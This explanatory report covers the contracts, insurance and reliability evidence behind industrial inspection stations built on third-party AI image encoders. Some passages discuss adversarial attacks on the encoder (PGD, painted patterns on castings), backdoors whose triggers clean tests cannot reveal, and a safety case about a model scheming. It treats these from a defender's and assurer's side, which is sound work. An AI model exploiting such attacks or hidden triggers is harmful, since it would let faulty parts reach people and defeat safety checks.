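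Disputes with European customers go to a single arbitrator in Dublin, and customers give up the right to join a class action. If one faulty update harmed 200 makers, each would have to pursue its own €6,000 claim, and many wouldn't bother.

Anthropic provides its service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate answers or uninterrupted service. OpenAI went slightly further in its May 2025 services agreement by promising that the service would match its documentation. A maker whose camera passes a cracked casting would struggle to prove a breach unless that documentation gives an error rate for altered photographs. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026. It still excludes indirect losses, according to text quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, and the archive's automated summary gives the same 12-month cap.

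Both providers offer an indemnity, a promise to pay if an outsider sues the customer, but it covers only intellectual property claims, not claims for injuries such as a broken wrist. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for a model's output also lapses if the customer combined the output with another firm's products, as most product makers do.

Customers also indemnify providers. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a maker had to cover claims against OpenAI related to the maker's application, with no cap on the amount. If the worker had sued OpenAI instead of the arm's maker, the maker could still have had to pay. Anthropic asks for less, but its customers must cover claims related to their inputs. A photograph of an adversarial pattern is an input, so Anthropic could arguably require the maker to cover the worker's claim. Terms like these weaken the provider's incentive to repair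 a fault that only the provider can repair.

Google goes further and restricts how customers may use its robotics models. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) offer no warranty for these models and put their use "completely at your own risk". They prohibit safety-critical use, including in any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A literal reading would exclude most industrial arms that work near people.

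The notice periods are short for machines that last ten years. Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend the service, without liability, if one of its own vendors cuts it off or if serving the customer becomes materially more expensive. It gives 30 days' notice of new prices and terms, but the contract doesn't require it to give notice of a change in a model's behaviour. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised notice if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and the customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that only shifted a maintenance assistant's urgency scores might not have counted as a material reduction.

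### Open-weight licences

Meta released the DINOv2 encoder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives no warranty and excludes nearly all liability. A maker who offers its own customers a warranty is solely responsible for it and must indemnify the encoder's contributors against any resulting claims. The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so Meta can't withdraw the encoder or change the terms for a copy that a maker already has.

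Other open-weight licences limit what users may do. Meta's policy for Llama 2 bans uses that risk death or injury and lists the operation of heavy machinery among them. OpenVLA contains Llama 2, so a firm that plans to fine-tune it for a large industrial arm should ask a lawyer whether the ban applies before collecting any demonstrations.

### What a factory expects from other suppliers

A manufacturer that buys bearings or sensors usually sends a purchase order with its own conditions. These conditions vary by industry, so the middle column below is only a rough guide.

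| | Common demand on a parts supplier | Model provider's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A specification with tolerances, and replacement of parts that miss it | No warranty (Anthropic), or conformity to the provider's documentation (OpenAI, 2025) |
| Changes | Notice before a changed part ships, and often samples to test | Notice of materially reduced functions (OpenAI, 2025) |
| End of supply | Time to place a last large order | 30 days' notice (Anthropic) |
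| Injury claims | Supplier pays if its part was at fault | Indemnity for intellectual property only |
| Maximum payment | Negotiated, often in line with the supplier's insurance | 12 months' fees |

Under a standard from the industry body JEDEC, suppliers of electronic parts should give at least 90 days' notice before shipping a changed component. Carmakers commonly insist on approving such changes.

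Model providers want to exclude lost production and cap their liability, and parts suppliers try to do the same. The bigger difference is that models lack a measurable specification. If a bearing is 0.1 mm too wide, both sides can measure it and agree that it is defective, but an encoder has no agreed tolerance for altered images.

A small manufacturer can't change OpenAI's terms through its own purchase orders, since OpenAI's 2025 agreement declared any terms in them "null and void". Large buyers can negotiate better terms. In terms that the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI accepted uncapped liability for injury or death caused by its negligence, agreed to refund unused fees for discontinued services, and dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it. Some of these concessions reflect federal limits on what agencies may sign, as well as bargaining power. The government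 still gets the service "as is" and normally can't recover lost profits.

A product maker can owe its customer more than it can recover from its model provider. A factory may demand €200,000 of cover for each incident from a camera maker that can recover only €6,000 from its provider, or nothing if the encoder was free. The camera maker must bear the difference or insure against it.

### Why shared failures are hard to insure

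Insurance works well when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers n products, each with probability p of causing a claim in a given year. The expected number of claims is np. Each product contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. If every pair of products has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p), so the total is

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 products and p = 0.01, the insurer expects ten claims a year whatever ρ is. The standard deviation is about 3 if ρ = 0, which makes a year with more than 20 claims very rare, but it rises to about 32 if ρ = 0.1.

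Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's claims more predictable. If 100,000 products fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of claims is only 3% of the expected number. If the correlation between failures is ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about three times the expected number, however many policies the insurer sells.

A simple case with the same numbers as the formula shows what a bad year could look like. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 there are about seven claims, and that once a century a fault in a shared encoder causes 323. The average is still ten and ρ is 0.1. An insurer that charged enough to cover ten claims a year would probably make a profit for a decade, because the chance of ten years without such a fault is 90%. At €100,000 a claim, the bad year would cost €32 million, while the insurer would have set aside €1 million for claims.

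Nobody knows the real value of ρ. Studies of correlated errors measured how often models give the same wrong answers, and many wrong answers never lead to a claim.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But the newsletter reports that they can't price the risk of one faulty model triggering thousands of claims at once. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, considers a hypothetical defect that spreads to 1,000 or 10,000 policyholders and concludes that no insurer has credibly priced this risk. Neither source estimates how likely such an event is or what it would cost in total.

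Allen also reports an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for insurability. In Allen's detailed account, these are the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers, but Allen's summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

Allen supports the point about average losses with cases that range from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, and include a fraud that used faked video of company executives. These cases have little in common, and claims over casting cameras might vary far less. The lack of information is a more serious problem for industrial products, because an insurer can't tell how many of its customers share an encoder if the customers don't know themselves.

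### What insurers have excluded

Many older liability policies may cover AI simply because they don't mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data firm Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them:

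| Form | What it removes from cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation), in general liability policies |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, in general liability policies |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

CG 35 08 matters most to product makers because insurers can use it to exclude generative AI from product liability cover. *Gallagher Re*, a summary of the reinsurance broker's report, notes that this insurance may otherwise pay when an AI system causes physical harm.

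It is unclear whether an inspection camera counts as generative AI. ISO's definition, as quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained model "with the ability to create content or responses". DINOv2 produces only embeddings, but an insurer could argue that the camera's "reject" is a response. American courts usually read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, though no leading case has yet tested these exclusions. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one of several causes of a loss.

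The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which leaves no room to argue that embeddings fall outside it. As Allen points out, a claimant's allegation that AI was involved would be enough for the insurer to refuse to pay.

Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those that sought approval, and state regulators granted over 80% of requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

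A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but some insurers may never do so. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He defends the forms, arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk might refuse the customer altogether. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

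### Policies written for AI

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Allen says the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and puts the highest limits on dedicated policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Those limits are tiny for OpenAI or Anthropic but ample for a firm with six engineers, though such a firm may have more trouble qualifying. Testudo, a start-up that sells through the Lloyd's of London market, designed its policy to cover injury, property damage and financial loss caused by generative AI. Before Testudo's planned launch at the end of 2025, Big I reported that the start-up would not insure vendors that customise or modify foundation models for a particular application. A factory that uses a fine-tuned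 assistant might therefore be able to get cover that is unavailable to the vendor that fine-tuned it.

Low limits per customer don't protect an insurer from a shared fault. If it sells €5 million of cover to each of 200 manufacturers whose products use the same encoder, one defect could in principle cost it €1 billion. The insurer could also cap its total payout for claims arising from one model, but if a defect affected all the customers, they would have to share the capped amount.

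### Whether insurance can reward better testing

Some researchers think insurers should set conditions for AI cover instead of excluding it. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers have commercial reasons to reduce risk, because safer customers mean lower premiums, more sales and fewer claims. Car insurance offers some support for this argument. American insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, and Allen credits its crash-test ratings with shaping car design for decades.

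*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, points to cyber insurance, where applicants answer long questionnaires about their safeguards and well-protected firms pay less. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes pricing AI cover on measured performance and controls, but Armilla sells such policies, so its account of how well this works is not independent. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI.

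Rewarding makers for testing their products would mainly reduce ordinary failures. In the example with 1,000 products, suppose better testing halves the roughly seven claims in a normal year but doesn't prevent failures of the shared encoder. The average falls from ten claims a year to fewer than seven, while the standard deviation stays at about 32. To reduce the standard deviation as well, an insurer would have to charge more to cover products that use an encoder many of its customers already use, much as a property insurer limits how many houses it covers in one flood plain.

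Insurers mostly lack the data for this kind of pricing. They would need to know which encoder and version each product contains, how many units are in use, and which model was involved in each claim. A mid-2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's market participants, which Allen quotes, found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

Insurers would also need evidence that better test results lead to fewer claims. Suppose testing halves the claim rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. Among 1,000 tested and 1,000 untested products, an insurer would expect five and ten claims in the first year. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. After five years, the expected totals would be 25 and 50, a fairly convincing difference if claims are independent, but by then many of the products may run on a different model.

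Claims records will be even less useful for a fault that appears once a century. An insurer could instead run the same altered images through all the products it covers and count how many fail together. It could require policyholders to give it access for this test as a condition of cover.

Insurers couldn't afford a very large shared loss even if they could estimate it accurately. Allen proposes that the US government cover part of a catastrophic AI loss, as it does for terrorism, and coordinate the collection of incident data. Government cover might bring insurers back, but if it were free, insurers and makers would have little reason to avoid the most widely used encoder.

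## What evidence of reliability would need to cover

An assurance case argues that a system is acceptably safe or reliable in a stated use, giving evidence for each claim. Aviation and nuclear engineering have long relied on such cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to machine learning, with standard patterns for the argument and a process for gathering evidence. AI companies now refer to them too, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes their adoption as limited and their suitability for general-purpose models as contested.

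The AMLAS process covers how a developer collects data and trains a model. A product maker that builds on someone else's encoder did neither, so it must get that evidence from the provider or make its case for reliability without it.

One example is an inspection station in a foundry that makes brake castings. A camera photographs each casting, another firm's encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, and the station maker's own small component passes or rejects the casting. Three rejects in a row stop the line. The station can fail by passing a cracked casting or by halting production for no reason.

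### The main claim and its limits

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), an assurance case's main claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. For the station, the claim might be: "With this encoder file and threshold, under the fitted lamps, the station passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 brake castings with a surface crack longer than 2 mm, and wrongly stops the line less than once a month."

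This claim doesn't cover 1 mm cracks, cracks below the surface or castings of another alloy. A buyer who needs those covered has to ask for more evidence. The main claim depends on seven narrower ones:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who holds it | If the provider won't share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder suits this use | Intended uses, known weaknesses, specification of castings and lamps | Provider and maker | Limit the claim to what the maker has tested |
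| The station copes with ordinary variation | Tests on cracked and sound castings in plant conditions | Maker and operator | Test without the provider's help |
| It withstands deliberate attack | Attack results, with the budget and the attacker's access | Maker if it has the weights, otherwise provider | Attack it from public models, restrict access, add another kind of test |
| The model and its data are sound | Signature, file hash, training-data records | Provider, apart from the file itself | Scan the file and assume it may contain hidden behaviour |
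| The backup fails on different castings | Both systems' results on the same castings | Operator | Choose a backup that uses a different physical method |
| Updates and outages do no harm | Change notices, availability records, tests with the connection cut | Provider for the records, maker for the tests | Run a downloaded model, or check for changes daily |
| Somebody will notice new failures | Logs, audit samples, other customers' incident reports | Operator, and provider for other customers | Pool reports with other makers |

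### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If the station misses a share p of cracked castings, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, a test with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time. So if the station catches all 3,000 cracked castings in a test, the result supports a miss rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

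Makers of medical implants already use this calculation to validate visual inspection. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) gives it as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R the share of correct results. According to the paper, high-risk inspections typically require C = 95% and R = 99%, which takes 299 tests. Raising R to 99.9% takes 2,995. The formula assumes no misses. After one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the maker needs about 4,700 cracked castings to support the same 0.1% bound.

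Sound castings don't count towards n, because they can't show whether the station misses cracks. If one casting in 200 has a crack, a foundry has to make 600,000 to get 3,000 cracked ones. A foundry with only a dozen cracked castings can show, at best, that the miss rate is below 22%. Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend that defective units make up 25% to 50% of a validation set, including borderline cases, and allow artificial defects if real ones are scarce. But an encoder may represent a saw-cut notch quite differently from a hairline crack, and then the bound would apply only to notches.

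The tests must also be independent. Ten pictures each of 300 cracked castings do not make 3,000 independent tests. If the results for two pictures of the same casting have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about 545 independent tests (3,000/5.5), which can only support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.55%.

False stops also depend on whether errors are independent. If the station wrongly rejects 0.5% of sound castings at random, three in a row would stop a line that makes 10,000 a day about once in 800 days. A dirty lens could cause three in a row within seconds. A test that only counts false rejects would not reveal this, so the maker also has to test with dirty lenses and failing lamps.

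Reliability also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the station misses 0.05% of cracks under new lamps and 0.5% under old ones. If the lamps are old 10% of the time, the average miss rate is 0.095%, just good enough. If they are old 20% of the time, it rises to 0.14%, and the main claim is false even though the software hasn't changed. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate contract for each operating situation, stating the assumed conditions and what the component guarantees under them. The station would need a miss rate for each state of the lamps and a sensor to check which state they are in.

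### Why the bound doesn't apply to an attacker

The 3/n bound assumes that the test castings and future castings are drawn at random from the same supply. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing the input. If one in a billion patterns of pixel changes hides a crack, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly not include such a pattern, but an attacker using PGD may find one within 20 steps.

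Running 3,000 attacks that all fail wouldn't give a bound, because the next attacker may use a better method. A certified radius gives a guarantee, but only against changes far smaller than altering every pixel of a photograph by up to 8/255.

The maker can get stronger evidence by splitting the claim about attacks in two. The first part could be that nobody outside the plant can alter a picture between the camera and the encoder. A security firm can test this without the encoder provider's help by trying to break into the camera link and the station's computer. The second part concerns marks on the casting itself. The maker can test stickers, paint and printed patterns on real cracked castings, and can limit the damage from patterns nobody thought to try by running ultrasonic tests on a sample of passed castings.

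If the maker has downloaded the encoder, it should also run PGD through the whole station, including any defence. If the maker uses a closed model, it can build attacks on several public encoders, preferably including a robust one, and test those attacks on the station.

### Where the model and its data came from

Signatures, hashes and scans give the maker evidence about the model file, but the maker usually can't inspect the training data, which only the provider holds. Clean tests can't replace that inspection, because a station with a backdoor can pass a test on all 3,000 castings if none of them carries the trigger.

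*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises operators to demand a software bill of materials from vendors and to ask where the AI models come from. It says the minimum contents of the bill are the same for AI as for other software, so a vendor could meet the minimum without describing the training data.

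If the provider won't describe its data, the maker should claim only that the file is authentic and passed a scan. The maker then has to argue that a backdoor would do limited harm, for example because the plant also tests brake castings with ultrasound.

### Whether the backup fails on the same castings

Testing an inspection station and its backup separately can make them look far safer together than they are. If each catches all of 300 cracked castings, each probably misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but this is valid only if their errors are independent. To support that figure without assuming independence, the operator would have to run 30,000 cracked castings through both systems without a joint miss.

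*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering dependence and common-cause failure. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist for estimating β, the share of failures with a common cause. The checklist gives values of up to 10% for sensors, depending on factors such as physical separation and differences in design. It was written for hardware, and two cameras that share an encoder could have a much higher β.

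The operator is usually the only party that knows both products, so it should ask each maker which encoder its product uses and which model labelled the training data. If a maker doesn't know or won't say which model labelled the data, the operator can assume a large overlap and choose an ultrasonic or X-ray test as the backup.

### Updates and outages

Test results apply only to the model the maker tested. When a provider replaces the model, the 3/n bound no longer holds, even if the new model is better on average. Rules for medical manufacturing, as Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe them, already require makers to revalidate inspection software after a change.

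If the maker has kept its photographs of the 3,000 cracked castings, it can revalidate by running them through the new model, which takes minutes. If the model misses none, the result supports the same 0.1% bound, but only if the maker didn't use those photographs to choose the new threshold. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps the one that catches every crack, the photographs no longer provide a fair test.

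A maker can also detect unannounced updates to an encoder more easily than updates to a chatbot, because the same photograph should produce the same embedding every time, apart from small rounding differences. If the maker sends one reference photograph every hour and the embedding changes noticeably, the provider has changed something. This works for a model that always runs on the same kind of server, but it could miss a fault that affects only 1% of requests.

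*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that explicit contracts between components would let a maker replace a foundation model and redo only the affected evidence. For the station, this would save only limited work because a new encoder changes every embedding. The maker has to redo the stored references, the threshold, the tests for ordinary variation and attacks, and the comparison with the backup, but can keep the evidence about the camera link, the ultrasonic tester and the mechanism that stops the line.

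Outages are much easier to test. A technician can disconnect the network while castings are moving and check that the station holds them instead of passing them. The same test should cover slow replies and misleading error codes, since both occur in real outages. The provider's availability record shows how often the plant should expect to lose production. If the provider won't supply that record, the maker can measure availability itself for a few months or run the encoder on the station's own computer.

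### Monitoring and incident reports

Zanon Diaz and colleagues suggest running a new inspection model in production for two or three months with its decisions hidden, while people continue inspecting as before. This reveals conditions that the test castings didn't include, without letting the model pass any parts. Afterwards, the plant can monitor the distribution of embeddings for drift and keep all images of defects and a random sample of the rest.

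An audit of products that passed inspection estimates the share of them that are defective, which is different from the share of defective products that the inspection missed. Say a foundry makes 10,000 castings, 100 of which have cracks, and the inspection station misses five. Only 0.05% of the passed castings then have cracks, although the station missed 5% of the cracked ones. If the plant tests 3,000 passed castings with ultrasound and finds no cracks, it can say that fewer than 0.1% of the castings it ships are cracked, but not that the station catches 99.9% of cracks. The foundry's customers may care more about the share of shipped castings that are cracked, but that share would rise if a bad batch of metal made cracks more common.

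No single plant can recognise a problem that appears only rarely in each of many products. If 200 stations with the same encoder each pass one oddly marked casting a year, every plant sees one strange error, and only someone with all the reports can see a pattern. CISA and its partners say that an AI vendor should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. But an encoder's provider may not know which products contain its model, and a university that released one for free may have nobody to receive reports. Station makers could share reports through a trade association, as long as they record which encoder each station contains.

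### Why a provider's own safety case may not fit

A maker might try to reuse the provider's safety case and add a section about its own product. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in a 12-week role-playing exercise, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

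The case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered Gemini's use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Google's researchers and outside reviewers had also left some objections unresolved.

The team based a new case mainly on RobotCorp's own controls, such as monitoring the generated code and building robots that tolerate some bad code. Even then, the case could only support a decision to invest in those controls and gather more evidence. It also had a weakness that an inspection station could share. It treated several controls as sufficient together, which requires that no single fault defeats them all, and the team did not resolve whether that was true.

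Scheming isn't a concern for a camera that compares embeddings, and a fictional company has no real test results. But a provider's report on an encoder could still be a poor match for a station if the tests used photographs of animals and different image processing, and the provider considered a 1% error rate excellent.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that providers supply safety evidence written for customers, as suppliers of other safety-critical components do. Under IEC 61508, a compliant component comes with a safety manual that states the conditions for its safe use. A few pages might be enough for an encoder. They could list the file's hash, the required image size and processing, the attack budgets tested, the types of image it did badly on, and what a new version would invalidate.

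### What standards and official guidance ask for

Existing standards cover the machinery around the model better than the model itself. The second-lowest of the four safety performance levels in IEC 61508 requires a function in continuous use to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing one machine would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, by the 3/n rule. Engineers instead combine tests with known failure rates for parts, redundant designs and strict development procedures. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an encoder's weights fail, so the evidence needed to supplement tests of the encoder is missing.

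ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, covers two arrangements: AI used inside a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The second suits the station better, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the encoder. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements.

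Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, covers the same topics. According to BSI, it includes "general considerations" on how security threats affect an AI system's safety, which doesn't sound like a test for adversarial examples. ISO/IEC (2026) list the third part, on examples of application, as a committee draft whose voting period closed on 11 April.

The EU's Machinery Regulation may apply well before its specific AI requirements are ready. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision to take machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science and technology. A maker who follows that advice can hardly ignore published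 attacks on the encoder it uses, though no rule specifies how many of them the station must withstand.

*Converging Safety and Security* (2026) explains that a draft European standard, prEN 50742, deals with how connections and corrupted data could affect a machine's safety functions. The standard could support the claim about the camera link, but it would probably not help with a pattern painted on a casting, because the camera would transmit that picture correctly.

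Standards for the AI Act may eventually cover more. Zanon Diaz and colleagues (2025) list standards in progress on robustness and cybersecurity, and one on measuring the accuracy of computer vision. They also cite an existing technical report that calls for stress tests and adversarial analysis. In May 2026, Taylor Wessing was still describing what makers should do until harmonised standards appear.

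CISA's guidance is the most practical of these documents for an operator. It advises plants to test AI outside production first, set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, and ask vendors whether their products can run without a constant internet connection. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than industrial equipment. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* gives makers and testers a common vocabulary for an attacker's aims and access, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

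| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What the station's maker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Published, with a second edition from 2010 | Failure data for neural networks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024, no requirements | A test that a product can pass or fail |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 still a draft at the last recorded stage, in April | Detailed treatment of attacks |
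| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | AI requirements, due by August 2028 |
| prEN 50742 | Draft in July | Tests for altered objects |
| AI Act standards on robustness and vision | In preparation when last reviewed | Agreed budgets and error rates |
| CISA's joint guidance | Published in December 2025, voluntary | Any duty on the provider |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Published in March 2025, voluntary | A pass mark |

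### What the White House accord's auditors will check

Outside auditors will soon examine some providers. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

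On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable.

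The auditors will assess controls against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to computer systems. Those risks are much graver than a missed crack, so it makes sense to start with them. But a provider could pass its audit with an encoder that fails completely under adversarial perturbations of 8/255. The reports go to a committee of the provider's own board, and the announced commitments give customers no right to see them.

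The accord also concerns frontier models, the most capable ones, from six American companies. Meta signed it, but DINOv2 is an image encoder from 2023 and hardly a frontier model. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, didn't sign. A station built on either model would gain little from the audits.

Auditors could still collect useful evidence at little extra cost. While checking a provider's internal controls, they could confirm that it signs its model files, records every change to a live model and tells customers about those changes. A one-page public statement on these three points would give thousands of product makers evidence they can't get today.

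### Testing each product or certifying the model once

Some of the station's claims already have accepted tests. Sampling theory covers ordinary variation, hashes and signatures establish that a file is authentic, and disconnecting the network shows what happens in an outage. A maker who hasn't run these tests can't blame missing standards or an uncooperative provider.

Researchers can test resistance to deliberate attacks with standard tools such as AutoAttack, but industry has not agreed on how large a perturbation to allow or what attack success rate is acceptable. No accepted test can rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Defects that two inspection systems both miss are simple to count, but few plants have enough cracked castings to estimate how often this happens. There is also no accepted value of β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, for products that share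 an encoder.

Certifying the encoder once would avoid much repeated work. If a competent attack test takes a specialist one month, 200 makers who each test the same encoder would use nearly 17 years of specialist time. Most of them couldn't find such a specialist. A central tester could also examine the training data, if the provider allowed it, and no number of product tests can replace that examination.

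But a certificate for the encoder alone could mislead. ΔCLIP resisted attacks far better on ImageNet than on satellite images, so a good result on everyday photographs would be weak evidence of robustness on images of castings. Fine-tuning could also undo the certified robustness. If manufacturers all chose the one certified encoder, more products would share any weakness the tester missed.

It is better to certify the encoder for what stays the same in every product and test each station for the rest. A certificate could cover the file's authenticity, the training data, the handling of updates, and results under attack on several kinds of image, including industrial ones. The station's maker would still have to test its own castings, lamps, threshold, fallback and backup. Resistance to attack needs testing on both the encoder and the station, because the decision component and the camera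 link can make the station harder or easier to fool than the encoder alone.

Gathering this evidence for a closed model depends on the provider's cooperation, but anyone can download the weights of a public encoder such as DINOv2 and attack them. A trade association of camera makers could therefore pay for one thorough set of tests on industrial images and publish the results with the hash of the weights file, without waiting for a new law or Meta's permission. It still couldn't examine the training data.
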